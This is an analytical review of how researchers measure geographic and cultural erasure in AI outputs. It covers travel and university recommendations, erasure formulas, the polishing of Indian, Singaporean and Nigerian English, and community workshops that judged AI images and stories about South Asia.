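For weekend city breaks, GPT-4o's average score for the United States against Europe was 1.71, meaning American cities appeared about five and a half times as often. DeepSeek's was −1.00, so it favoured European cities by nearly three to one. Gemini's was 3.86, or about 47 to one. But Gemini got the same score against Asia, which is what would happen if no city from either continent remained in its data. If so, the 47 depends on the choice to add 0.5 and isn't a measured ratio, and adding 0.1 instead would give a far larger number from the same answers.

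To keep their dataset manageable, Rienecker and colleagues dropped anything that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers on a topic, so European and Asian cities could disappear from the data. This rule is reasonable for comparing popular brands, but it is a serious problem for measuring omission because it removes the rarely mentioned places that such a measure is supposed to find. No entity from Africa or South America remained in the eight topics they sorted by region, so they could not analyse either continent separately.

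They also compared the recommendations with visitor numbers. Nine of GPT-4o's top ten weekend cities were American, while eight of the ten cities that international travellers visit most are in Asia. But foreign arrivals are a poor guide to weekend breaks, which people usually take near home. Gemini's top choice, Asheville in North Carolina, is sensible for someone in Atlanta but strange for someone in Stockholm. The researchers asked in English from Sweden and gave no location, so a better answer would have started with a question about where the user lived.

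*Where Should I Study?* (2025) evaluates university recommendations with a Geographic Representation Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how many universities each country has. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.96 for the United States and 0.84 for South Africa, yet its recommendations covered only 48% of the world's countries. Those of a Gemma model covered 17.4%. A model can therefore score high for individual countries while omitting more than half of the world's countries. Counting existing universities also favors rich countries, which have had more money to build them.

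Another option is to compare AI with the tool it is replacing. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) put questions about 1,901 news events from nine countries to three search engines and to GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, all with web search. They recorded where the cited news outlets were based. For people searching from their own country in their own language, the search engines returned 41.3% domestic news. The language models returned 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points less, or roughly 30 to 38%.

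This baseline measures what changes when someone in Lima switches from Google to a chatbot, without requiring agreement on the ideal proportion of domestic news. It doesn't show that 41.3% was fair. Kerche and colleagues cite evidence that search engines favour richer countries, so a chatbot could match the search engines exactly and still neglect poorer countries. They also chose the nine Latin American countries that a global news database mentions most, which leaves out places such as Bolivia and Honduras, where the problem may be worse.

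### Themes in descriptions of cities

A city can appear in thousands of answers and still be described in only one way. To measure this kind of simplification, Qadri and colleagues used an earlier Google model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, to generate descriptions of 50 cities. They collected ten answers to each of five prompts per city, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. In December 2022, professional data labellers in India marked which of nine themes each description contained, including culture, economy, history and social issues. Three labellers read each description, and a theme counted as present if at least two marked it.

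Eight of the ten cities with the highest culture scores were Western, while nine of the ten with the lowest were in Africa or Asia. The pattern was nearly reversed for economy scores, with seven of the top ten cities in Africa or Asia. African cities had significantly lower culture scores than those in Europe, North America and Latin America, and significantly higher economy scores than those on every other continent.

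PaLM's descriptions of African cities mentioned culture slightly more often than the economy (21.4% versus 20.0%). They seem focused on the economy only in comparison with its descriptions of cities on other continents.

The 21.4% is harder to interpret because one of the five prompts asked about culture directly. Four asked for a general description, but the fifth was "Write a few paragraphs about the culture of" the city. If PaLM's responses to that prompt all described culture, and the raters marked them that way, that prompt alone would bring the culture score to about 20%. Culture would then have hardly ever come up in descriptions of African cities unless the prompt asked for it, which is a worse result than the published average suggests. Another possibility is that PaLM's responses often left out culture even when the prompt asked for it. Separate scores for the five prompts would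 show which explanation is right.

The culture theme is also not neutral. The instructions to raters described it as "art, architecture, museums, language", and the sample paragraph was about the Eiffel Tower, cafes, wine and fashion of Paris. Among the most typical words in descriptions labelled culture were "architecture", "buildings", "famous" and "museums". These are real parts of culture, but they are the parts that a European capital displays most prominently. Raters might well have labelled a paragraph about the trading families and bargaining customs of a Lagos market as economy. The measure may therefore partly record how closely a description resembles one of Paris.

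The finding is still informative under a narrow definition of culture, because PaLM mentioned architecture and art so unevenly even though every city on the list has both. The measure is weaker evidence about culture in the broader sense. Researchers could test it by having residents of Lagos, Dhaka and Vienna mark the passages they consider cultural and checking how far they agree with the original raters.

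Counting themes also ignores length and accuracy. A passing reference to a museum scores the same as three paragraphs on music. One published sample calls Lagos the capital of Nigeria, although the capital moved to Abuja in 1991. This didn't affect the score because the raters were asked only to mark themes.

#### Counting repeated words

The Cultural Flattening Score that Urman and colleagues built for image prompts doesn't need human raters or a list of themes. It combines two proportions. *Prevalence* is the share of the words added for a place that are distinctive of that place. *Spread* is the share of prompts that contain at least one of its ten most distinctive words. The score is their average:

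*flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2*

The researchers state that prevalence and spread indicate flattening only when both are high, and that they chose the ordinary average to penalise places where one is high and the other low. The ordinary average doesn't do this, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together) would. Swiss and Nordic settings have low prevalence, between 15 and 22%, and very high spread. Suppose one of them has a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90, while another place has 0.45 and 0.55. The ordinary average ranks the first as more flattened, by 0.54 to 0.50, whereas the geometric mean ranks it as less flattened, by 0.40 to 0.50. Switzerland may therefore rank first partly because the researchers used the ordinary average.

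The formula also can't distinguish an insulting cliché from a harmless one. "Pyramid", "sphinx" and "hieroglyph" dominated the words added for Egypt, and the researchers had to read the lists to decide which words were stereotypes.

A measure that rewards accuracy may encourage simplification. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that language models which came closer to a culture's typical answers also gave less varied ones, at the expense of marginalised groups within that culture. If 70% of a country's people hold one view, a model that always expresses it will often look accurate, even though it never expresses the views of the other 30%. Evaluations of how well a model matches a culture should therefore also measure how varied its answers are.

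### Geographic erasure and its opposite

The best-known formula for erasure comes from Amazon. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues took the probabilities that a model gives to 127 country names after "I live in" and rescaled them to add up to 100%. Because a prompt's wording affects the probabilities, they combined the results from 955 variations, such as "She lives in" or "You are a citizen of".

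The baseline, each country's share of the world's English speakers, came from a list on Wikipedia. A country counts as erased if this share is more than three times the probability that the model gives it. The overall score adds up the shortfalls of the erased countries:

*erasure = sum of [true share × log(true share ÷ model's share)]*

If a country has 8% of the world's English speakers but a model gives it a probability of 1%, the ratio is 8, so the country counts as erased and adds 0.08 × ln 8, or about 0.17, to the score. A country with a hundredth as many English speakers and the same ratio adds only 0.0017. Schwöbel and colleagues gave large populations more weight on purpose, because neglecting them affects more people. A model could therefore neglect dozens of small countries and still receive an excellent overall score, but a plain count of erased countries would reveal the neglect.

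The threshold of three has no moral basis. The researchers chose it because it was the whole number that brought their score closest to a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They mention that an American guideline on fair hiring would imply a threshold of 1.25, which would count many milder cases. With a threshold of three, a country with a ratio of 2.9 adds nothing to the score.

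The study tested ten models: four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, one GPT-NeoX and two open copies of LLaMA. Of the 127 countries, 105 were never erased, while five were erased by all ten models: Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", though Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. These models are now only of historical interest, and none had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

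Most of the imbalance the study found in GPT-NeoX was already present in the Pile, the collection of text used to train it. Measured against the world's English speakers, the model and the Pile both had an erasure score of 0.46. When the researchers instead used the number of times each country appeared in the Pile as the baseline, the model's score fell to 0.08, which means it reproduced the proportions of its training text quite closely.

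Liu and colleagues asked in 2026 why a model should match the world's English speakers. The answer matters because each baseline implies a different remedy. If the standard is the training text, GPT-NeoX needs little repair. If it is the English-speaking population, developers could add text from Pakistan and Nigeria or adjust the model after training. Schwöbel and colleagues adjusted GPT-2 after training, which greatly reduced the score but made the model about 5% worse at predicting ordinary text. However, a model that completes "I live in" with "Pakistan" more often hasn't necessarily learned anything about Pakistan.

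The English-speaker baseline counts people in China only if they speak English, so a model could almost never mention China and the measure would still show little erasure. Estimates of English speakers often rely on people's own reports, and people differ widely in what they count as speaking English. Where no estimate exists, as in much of central Africa, a country isn't among the 127, so it can't be counted as erased, however rarely a model mentions it.

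#### When matching population counts as erasure

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test based on the opposite idea of fairness. It uses 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, but the questions don't name one. For instance, "What is the emergency phone number?" has different answers in Spain and Mexico, and the Spanish wording doesn't indicate which country is meant. The researchers asked the questions in 12 languages, collected the right answers for 49 places, and tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

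Their regional score is also a ratio:

*regional bias = share of the model's answers that fit a place ÷ share expected from the answer list*

The expected share gives each country that uses a language roughly the same weight, adjusted where countries share an answer. A result below 1 means under-representation, which the paper equates with erasure. In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and neglected Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

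If a model divided its answers to Spanish questions among places exactly in proportion to population, Schwöbel and colleagues' method would give it an erasure score of zero, with Spanish speakers as the baseline. Mor-Lan and colleagues' method would count the same model as erasing Honduras. They compare 20 Spanish-speaking places, so an equal share is about 5% of the answers. Mexico has roughly a quarter of the world's native Spanish speakers and would score about 5, while Honduras has about 2% and would score 0.4.

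The real models fell in between. Representation rose slowly with population. A place with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher. Population explained 41% of the variation between places on this logarithmic scale. The rest could have other causes, such as wealth or the amount of text online.

For this kind of question, neither proportion seems the right goal. A model that gives the Honduran number in 2% or 5% of its answers doesn't help someone in Tegucigalpa who needs an ambulance. The useful reply is to ask where the person is or to list the numbers by country.

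Mor-Lan and colleagues found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant encourages such lists. After this training, models neglected fewer places within a language, but they added American answers even when the question was in another language. Averaged over all 32 models, answers in languages other than English included the American one 50% of the time, although it was correct in only 26% of cases. Much of the excess came from replies that gave the local answer and then the American one. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of replies. Such replacement is much closer to what people normally mean by erasure and should be counted separately.

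A model may also contain information about a culture that doesn't appear in what it writes. Schwöbel and colleagues treated next-word probabilities as a sign of a model's knowledge. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested knowledge of mythology in 18 open models and found that this can be misleading. In 51 to 76% of the cases examined, the model's internal numbers held the information, but it was lost at the last step, where those numbers become probabilities for words. Only 10 to 33% of cases looked like missing knowledge. A low count of outputs is still a fault from the user's point of view, but it doesn't show that developers need more text about the culture. They may need to fix how the model uses the information it already has.

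### What happens to "Kindly do the needful"

Sometimes the baseline is right there in the user's own text. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, studied what happens when people ask a language model to polish their English. They compiled 108 *markers*, which are words, polite formulas and constructions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. The Singaporean particle "lah", which can soften a statement, is one. Their Identity Erasure Rate is the proportion of markers that disappear:

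*Identity Erasure Rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) ÷ markers in the original*

"Kindly do the needful and revert back" is a familiar request in Indian office emails, meaning roughly "please do what is necessary and reply". It contains three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If a model turns it into "Please complete the task and respond promptly", the erasure rate is (3 − 0) ÷ 3 = 1, or complete erasure. If only "revert back" survives, the rate is (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67.

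The researchers gave 1,490 texts to five small open models: Mistral-7B, Apertus-8B, DeepHat-7B, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-8B. They didn't test the large commercial assistants that most office workers use. The main instruction was "Make this text more professional & grammatically correct".

#### Twelve per cent or fifty-three?

With that instruction, the models erased about 12% of markers per text on average. The same study also reports that, in the same outputs, they erased 1,657 of a possible 3,120 markers (53.1%).

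Texts that had no markers to lose almost certainly explain this. Suppose 78 of 100 texts contain no markers and the other 22 contain two each. A model that removes one marker from each of those 22 texts has erased half the markers. But if the other 78 count as zero erasure, the average erasure per text is only 11%.

Navneet and colleagues write that they excluded texts without markers and that every text they selected had at least one. Neither statement fits their numbers. The 1,490 texts contained only 624 markers in total, and 539 of the texts were American English, included for comparison. The averages for each model are also based on all 1,490 texts.

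The 53% is therefore the better measure of how likely a marker is to disappear, which is what most readers will want to know. The paper's summary gives an overall rate of about 10%, averaged over three instructions, which a reader could take to mean that nine markers in ten survive. The zeros also shrink the differences between models. Mistral-7B's published rate is 20.5% and Qwen3-8B's is 3.5%. If a little under a quarter of the texts contained markers, which would reconcile the two averages, Mistral removed roughly nine markers in ten from those texts and Qwen3 about one in seven.

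Polite and social expressions were erased most often, at 71.5%, compared with 56.3% for grammatical constructions such as "discuss about" and 37.1% for distinctive vocabulary. However, the instruction asked for correct grammar, and many editors, including some in India, would call "discuss about" a mistake. The metric counts its removal as a loss even if the writer would have welcomed it.

#### Why the heaviest erasers seem to keep the meaning best

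The study also measures how much of the meaning survives. The Semantic Preservation Score compares the embeddings of the original and the output, and a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The two measures put the five models in exactly the same order, so the more a model erased, the more meaning it appeared to preserve:

| Model | Identity Erasure Rate | Semantic Preservation Score |
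|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (most erasure) | 0.205 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-8B (least erasure) | 0.035 | 0.589 |

Replacing "kindly" with "please" hardly changes a text's embedding, so a model can erase every marker with a few such substitutions and still score highly for similarity of meaning. This makes the combination of similar meaning and lost markers, which Navneet and colleagues call a paradox, less puzzling. If "kindly" also shows a senior colleague that the writer respects their position, replacing it removes part of the meaning but barely lowers the score.

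That explains Mistral's results but not those of Qwen3, whose outputs kept the markers but drifted far from the original. The researchers suggest that Qwen3's training included more varieties of English, which might account for the markers but not for the drift. Another explanation may be that the software looks for a marker anywhere in the output. If a model quotes the original, discusses it or offers several versions, the markers are still there, but the extra text lowers the similarity. Qwen3-8B can write out its reasoning before it answers, which would have this effect if that text was included. This is a guess, but reading a few dozen outputs would show whether it is right.

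#### Markers that survive in name only

In another condition, the researchers asked the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions". The erasure rate per text fell by 29%, from 11.6% to 8.2%, and the meaning score rose slightly. Adding this instruction looks like an easy and effective remedy.

Some of the improvement may be illusory because of what the researchers call *false preservation*, where a marker stays in the text but no longer serves its purpose. For example, a model might keep "kindly" but delete "Respected sir" and shorten everything around it, turning a deferential request into a brisk order. The metric still counts "kindly" as preserved because it only checks whether the word is present. In Mistral's outputs, false preservation rose from 8% to 23% when the model was prompted for cultural voice.

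The formula also rewards a model for adding markers. Suppose a model adds "Respected sir" to the email about the needful and keeps everything else. The output has four markers instead of three, so the rate is (3 − 4) ÷ 3, or −0.33. The paper gives zero as perfect preservation, so a caricature of Indian English would score better than an output that preserved the original exactly.

Only someone who knows the variety well can judge whether "kindly" still sounds deferential, and no speakers of the three varieties judged the outputs. Navneet and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a study with speakers. They did use another language model to check whether outputs preserved the markers, and its results matched the automatic count 89% of the time. Agreement between two programs is some evidence that the count works as intended, but it can't show that the lost markers mattered to anyone. The figures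 for false preservation have the same limitation. In the paper's example, "Kindly" appears in the same position before and after, and only the researchers' label, "flattened", indicates a change.

### Who chose what to count

Speakers and residents contributed to some of these measures, mostly by translating questions or supplying answers. Researchers made nearly all the decisions about what to count and what to compare it with.

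| Metric | What may be erased | Baseline | Who chose the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission in travel advice (Qadri and colleagues) | 22 world regions | None stated; the 10% threshold is close to equal shares | Researchers |
| Simplification in city descriptions (Qadri and colleagues) | The range of themes used for a city | Descriptions of cities on other continents | Researchers; raters in India applied them |
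| Regional preference (Rienecker and colleagues) | Cities, brands and universities outside the favoured region | Equal numbers for the two regions compared | Researchers, with questions written by GPT-4o |
| Domestic news (Kerche and colleagues) | News outlets in the user's own country | Results from search engines | Researchers |
| Cultural Flattening Score (Urman and colleagues) | Variety in the words added for a place | Words added for other places | Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts; software selected the words |
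| Geographic erasure (Schwöbel and colleagues) | 127 countries | Share of the world's English speakers | Researchers, using a Wikipedia list |
| Regional bias (Mor-Lan and colleagues) | 49 places | Roughly equal weight for places that share a language | Researchers; bilingual annotators translated the questions and supplied the answers |
| Identity Erasure Rate (Navneet and colleagues) | 108 markers of three varieties of English | The user's original text | Researchers, drawing on studies by linguists |

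## How communities judge AI images and stories about themselves

Some researchers show people AI-generated pictures or stories about their own culture, ask what is wrong with the portrayals, and base their categories of problems on the answers. Much of this work comes from South Asia.

### Focus groups in 2023 and 2024

The focus groups that discussed the Peshawar pictures were an early example. Qadri and colleagues sorted the participants' complaints into three kinds of failure. Sometimes the image generators didn't recognise a subject at all, such as the style of the Bangladeshi painter Zainul Abedin. Sometimes they depicted a more dominant culture instead, as when pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day", which commemorates people who died demanding official status for Bengali, contained Hindi text. They also repeated tropes. Pictures of the daily life of Dalits, the group at the bottom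 of India's caste hierarchy, showed dirt and hardship but none of the songs or dances that a Dalit academic wanted to see. The researchers chose the pictures themselves, so they call the study "community-centered rather than participatory".

In *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) let 25 Indian participants suggest prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generated the pictures in front of them. The prompt "Indian women in Suits" produced pictures of women in sarees. (In Indian English, a woman's suit can also mean a tunic with trousers, but a saree is wrong either way.) The researchers named two harms. *Exoticism* exaggerates a few features of a culture at the expense of accurate detail. *Cultural misappropriation*, as they use the term, puts details from one culture into the setting of another, such as a breakfast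 plate that mixes dishes from distant regions of India. Participants also complained that pictures of Indian festivals left out Muslims and the north-east. But the study had no Muslim participants and only one from the north-east, so it provides little evidence of how those groups would want to appear.

### Five ways a picture can be wrong

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri and three other Google researchers studied how 37 people reach such judgements, 15 in India and 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Local partners advised on which social divisions mattered, and the Pakistani group included speakers of Balti and Burushaski from the far north. The sample was mostly young and well educated, with 30 of the 37 under 35 and 31 educated to undergraduate or postgraduate level.

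Each participant first wrote prompts that combined part of their identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women outside a particular mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the pictures, and the participants commented on their own set alone. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then met for four-hour workshops, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India, where they discussed the pictures and tried to improve them by rewording the prompts. The researchers don't name the model, so nobody can check whether a newer version still has the same faults.

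From the comments and transcripts, the researchers drew five dimensions:

- *Incorrectness* means getting a particular physical thing wrong. Sri Lankan participants couldn't get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in their country.
- *Missingness* is the absence of things people expect of a place. One woman noticed that the pictures of Sri Lanka never showed post offices, railway stations or beaches, although "we are an island".
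- *Specificity* concerns whether a detail belongs to the right subculture. An Indian participant thought that some saris looked northern, or "mainstream India", and pointed out that a Marathi sari is a little different.
- *Coherence* concerns whether the parts of a picture belong together in real social life. A Pakistani woman had never seen women wear jewellery at the Press Club, where they go to protest. The women in the picture looked as if they had come "for a picnic".
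- *Connotation* is what a picture suggests beyond what it shows. A young Pakistani man objected that every man had a beard, and pointed to a beardless man in the room. The group connected the beards with Western stereotypes of Pakistanis.

The complaints came from the participants, but the five names and the boundaries between them came from the researchers.

### What software could score

The researchers expect thin methods to suit incorrectness, because a picture of the Lotus Tower, for instance, can be checked against the real building. They expect the more social dimensions to need human interpretation, but say this division still needs testing. The division is probably too strict. Once Sri Lankans have said that beaches matter, for example, software can count how many of a thousand pictures contain one, though it can't determine how many should. A classifier could learn to distinguish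 regional saris if people who know them labelled enough examples.

Even the complaint about beards depends partly on a count, since it would be much weaker if most men in a larger sample were clean-shaven. But counting can't show that the beards suggest a stereotype. Coherence looks hardest to automate, because a rule against jewellery at the Press Club would be useless almost everywhere else, and nobody could write down every such rule.

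In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can apply a community's criteria. They held workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. They used the workshops to write yes/no checklists for six objects, including a guide cane, a braille notetaker and a Kerala racing boat. GPT-4o then applied the checklists to 50 pictures of each object, and a researcher who had led the relevant workshops did the same by hand.

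GPT-4o's judgments matched the researcher's 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% of the time on the shape of the boat's stern and 39% on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern. All three judgments concern incorrectness, which should be the easiest dimension to automate.

GPT-4o and the researcher agreed on whole pictures 78 to 88% of the time. But the researcher rejected most of the pictures, so a program that rejected every one would also have agreed often. For pallanguzhi, a Tamil board game, the researcher approved only 18% of the pictures, so this program would have agreed 82% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Across the six objects, it would have done better than GPT-4o on four, tied on one and done worse only on the cane. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may well be better at recognising shapes.

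Better vision wouldn't determine what belongs on the checklist. When Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own checklist, it required a braille notetaker to have a display for visual feedback, which is of no use to a blind person. A better-informed model could avoid that mistake. But the blind participants also wanted pictures to show a braille keyboard, even though many notetakers have an ordinary one, because a braille keyboard emphasised tactile culture and supported their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. More knowledge of notetakers would not reveal that choice, because it depends on how the participants want others to see them.

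General-purpose scores are a poor measure of how faithfully AI images depict a culture. *Culture in Action* (2025) reports that standard measures of how well an image matches its prompt correlated below 0.15 with people's ratings of cultural faithfulness. A purpose-built score, which also penalised exaggerated and invented details, reached 0.42 to 0.47. That correlation is clearly better but still far too weak for the score to replace the raters.

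### Flattery, realism and diversity

The Pakistani participants who debated whether AI should leave out the electricity poles also disagreed about women's clothes. Some felt that showing only traditional dress made the country look backward. A young woman from Punjab replied that pictures should represent "the culture as opposed to a small minority of women". She didn't expect to see a crop top in a picture of a bazaar, "even though that is very me". The man who had complained about the beards answered that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society".

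His suggestion would satisfy much of both positions, but only for a set of pictures. Both participants accepted traditional dress in itself and disagreed about how often it should appear, but someone who scores each picture separately has to decide whether the dress is right or wrong. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement about frequency, and developers might respond by putting every woman in the same compromise outfit.

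A participant from Kashmir observed that people elsewhere add Muslims to make a picture more diverse, but Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. When she asked for a Kashmiri woman, she didn't want to see only women in hijabs. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim. A metric that counted hijabs as evidence of diversity would have given higher scores to pictures with more women in hijabs, even if they left out other Kashmiri women. Adding Muslims can repeat a cliché in pictures of Kashmir, but it can also correct the omission that other participants noticed in pictures of Indian festivals.

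Other disagreements came from gaps in people's knowledge. Two participants from northern Pakistan described how they celebrate Nauroz (their spelling of Nowruz). One came from Skardu, where people hold contests to see whose egg breaks, and the other remembered music and sports. A woman from Punjab had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If she had rated a picture of an egg contest alone, she might have marked it as a mistake. Conversation can fill these gaps, but it can't by itself settle disagreements about how modern Pakistan should look.

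Discussion also changes how participants judge images. A Sri Lankan woman said that after discussing a picture together, everyone would have "a more keen eye" for the next one. The participants may therefore have noticed faults that most Sri Lankans would miss, or adopted the views of the most confident speaker. Because they had all commented alone beforehand, the researchers could have compared their judgements before and after the workshop, but they report no such comparison.

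### One New Year picture, judged twice

In the Sri Lankan workshop, two men criticised a picture of a family celebrating New Year, and their comments are in the right-hand column below. The thin evaluation is invented and assumes the prompt was "a Sri Lankan family in traditional dress celebrating New Year". It follows a common automatic method in which software turns the prompt into simple questions and another model answers them.

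| Part of the picture | Thin evaluation | Thick evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| People | A family is present: pass | The older person looks Sri Lankan, but the mother looks European |
| Clothes | Traditional dress is present: pass | The clothes look Tamil, and a boy seems to be wearing a sari |
| Decorations | Festive lanterns are present: pass | The lanterns look Chinese |
| Symbols of the festival | No question, because the prompt names none | Nothing marks the Sinhalese New Year |
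| Result | 3 out of 3 | "Two out of five", with reasons |

The picture passes the thin evaluation because each item in it is plausible separately. Sri Lankans hang lanterns mainly for Vesak, a Buddhist festival in May, but a checker who looked up only whether they use festive lanterns would find that they do. One of the men also gave a rating of two out of five. If the developers received only that rating, they would know that something was wrong but not what to change.

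The thick evaluation is also limited by who commented. Both men who commented on this picture listed Sinhala as their language, and the study quotes none of the group's three Tamil speakers on it. Sri Lanka's Sinhalese and Tamils both celebrate New Year in mid-April, so Tamil clothes are a mistake only if the family is supposed to be Sinhalese. The Tamil speakers might have judged the clothes differently, though probably not the boy in the sari. Two comments on one picture also can't show whether the model usually makes these mistakes.

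To collect some of this detail at scale, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gathered ratings of 3,637 pictures for *CulturalFrames*. The pictures came from Flux 1.0-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image, and covered family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture, explained their objections, and recorded whether the picture failed on something stated in the prompt or only implied by it, such as the priest and sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. The pictures missed expectations 44% of the time. Raters blamed stated details in 68% of these failures and implied details in 49%; some failures involved both.

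Agreement between the raters was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They never met, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from gaps in knowledge, as with Nauroz, and how much from different aims, as with the women's clothes. Their overall scores also correlated only weakly (−0.21) with whether they saw a stereotype, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would learn little about connotation.

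### From focus groups to 540 stories

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used stories about India to test whether categories that come from a community can support a much larger study. Nine people in focus groups and fifteen in individual sessions read English stories by GPT-4 about weddings, festivals, childhood and daily life in places they knew, and marked whatever seemed wrong. All 24 participants came from one academic institution, and their average age was about 24. Three coders sorted the comments into 18 groups, which the team merged into seven categories. The last column of the table below compares the categories with the dimensions from the picture workshops.

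| Category | Example from a story | Nearest dimension for pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears the mundavalya, an ornament only for the bride and groom | Coherence |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a single wedding | Coherence |
| Cliché | The aroma of filter coffee wakes a man in South India | Connotation |
| Oversimplification | A meal in Kolkata includes "Kolkata fish curry", which is not a particular dish | Specificity |
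| Factual error | Latur, a district prone to drought, is known for its prosperous farms | Incorrectness |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | "Phuphaji", a word for an uncle, refers to an aunt | None |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas | Coherence |

Missingness has no counterpart, partly because readers marked problems by highlighting words and could not highlight what was absent. Participants could still mention an absence in conversation, but in the large study that followed, readers of a story with no local detail would have had little to mark.

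For that study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 annotators from 71 places across India through AI4Bharat, a research lab in Chennai. Each read five stories set in a place they knew, some in English and some in their own language. The stories came from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Aya 32B. Annotators could mark anything that didn't fit the seven categories as "Other". Participants in the picture workshops wrote their own prompts, but here the researchers wrote them, based on Hofstede's model of culture as layers of symbols, heroes, rituals and values.

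The annotators marked 2,925 problems, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories. The problems include spelling mistakes and plot holes as well as clichés, which the instructions described as "not necessarily errors". The annotators were looking for faults, and they read no stories by people. An Indian novelist who wrote about an unfamiliar town might get several marks too, so the 88% figure shows that problems were common but doesn't measure how much worse AI is than a human writer.

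Stories in nine languages with less online text, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many problems as stories in English. Most of the additional problems were faulty language. Cultural inaccuracies were less common, at 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English, apparently because the stories contained fewer cultural details to get wrong. Stories set in towns of under 100,000 people had about one more problem than those set in cities of over a million.

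The comparison of models shows why the number of details matters. Bhagat and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the culturally specific items in each story, such as foods, clothes and customs:

| Model | Problems per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 74 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
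| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 76 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 46 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 70 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama had the fewest problems per story but ranked fourth by the share of items it got wrong, because its stories contained little local detail. A developer who aimed only to reduce the number of problems could do so by removing cultural detail from the stories, which would be erasure by omission. All six models came out by mid-2025, so the table is more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current systems.

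The relatability ratings also correlated only modestly with the number of problems (−0.27). Whether readers recognised their own lives in a story evidently depended on much besides its problems, and the seven categories don't capture those other factors.

Bhagat and colleagues then asked whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They turned the marked problems into 1,683 questions. For example, one story had placed a statue of the soldier Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground in Manipur, so a question asked where the statue stands. The models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages, and most models did about as well on questions drawn from their own mistakes. Over 40% of the English questions were true/false or multiple choice, so some correct answers were guesses. Even so, the models often seem to have had the right information and not used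 it, as in the tests of mythology. Having a model check its draft might therefore help more than extra data about Manipur.

The categories still worked for finding and sorting faults at a larger scale, but scaling up removed the conversation. There were 540 stories and 108 people read five each, so every story had a single reader. If one person in Chennai found the filter coffee in a story tiresome and another found it homely, the data would contain only one of those reactions.

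### Four objections

The most obvious objection is that the samples are too small. That matters less for discovering problems than for measuring how common they are. If one person in ten would raise a certain complaint, the chance that nobody in a random sample of 37 would raise it is only 2% (0.9³⁷), though it rises to 31% for a national group of 11. But the participants were not a random sample, and a complaint common among older villagers could easily be absent from a group of young graduates. The researchers behind the thick evaluations say they wanted to capture a range of interpretations and didn't try to represent any culture exhaustively.

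Critics can also object to the amount of work involved. The workshops took 148 hours of participants' time, not counting travel, translation and analysis, and a company may test dozens of versions of a model in a year. The researchers accept that thick evaluation doesn't scale well, but reply that their findings show the limits of scale itself. This is a fair criticism of universal metrics, but it doesn't help someone who has to test a new version within days.

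Their more practical answer is to combine thick and thin methods. The cost can be small. At 1,000 rupees each, all 108 annotators for the stories cost roughly $1,200. To save more, Johnson and colleagues suggest having a language model draft a checklist, asking a few community members to look it over, and holding full workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. GPT-4o's draft was close to the community's version for the Kasavu saree of Kerala but not for the braille notetaker.

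The workshops weren't meant to show which model is better, and the 2023 study warned readers not to treat it as a verdict on any model. Community categories can produce a ranking, as they did for the stories, but the ranking changes with the measure. Workshops can instead help show what a better output would look like. *Beyond Bias* (Singh, 2026) describes nine workshops in India, with over 200 participants, in which artists and cultural practitioners adapted image models using data they had helped to collect. Comparing the results with those of mainstream systems helped them notice missing cultural details and gave them a concrete alternative to point to.

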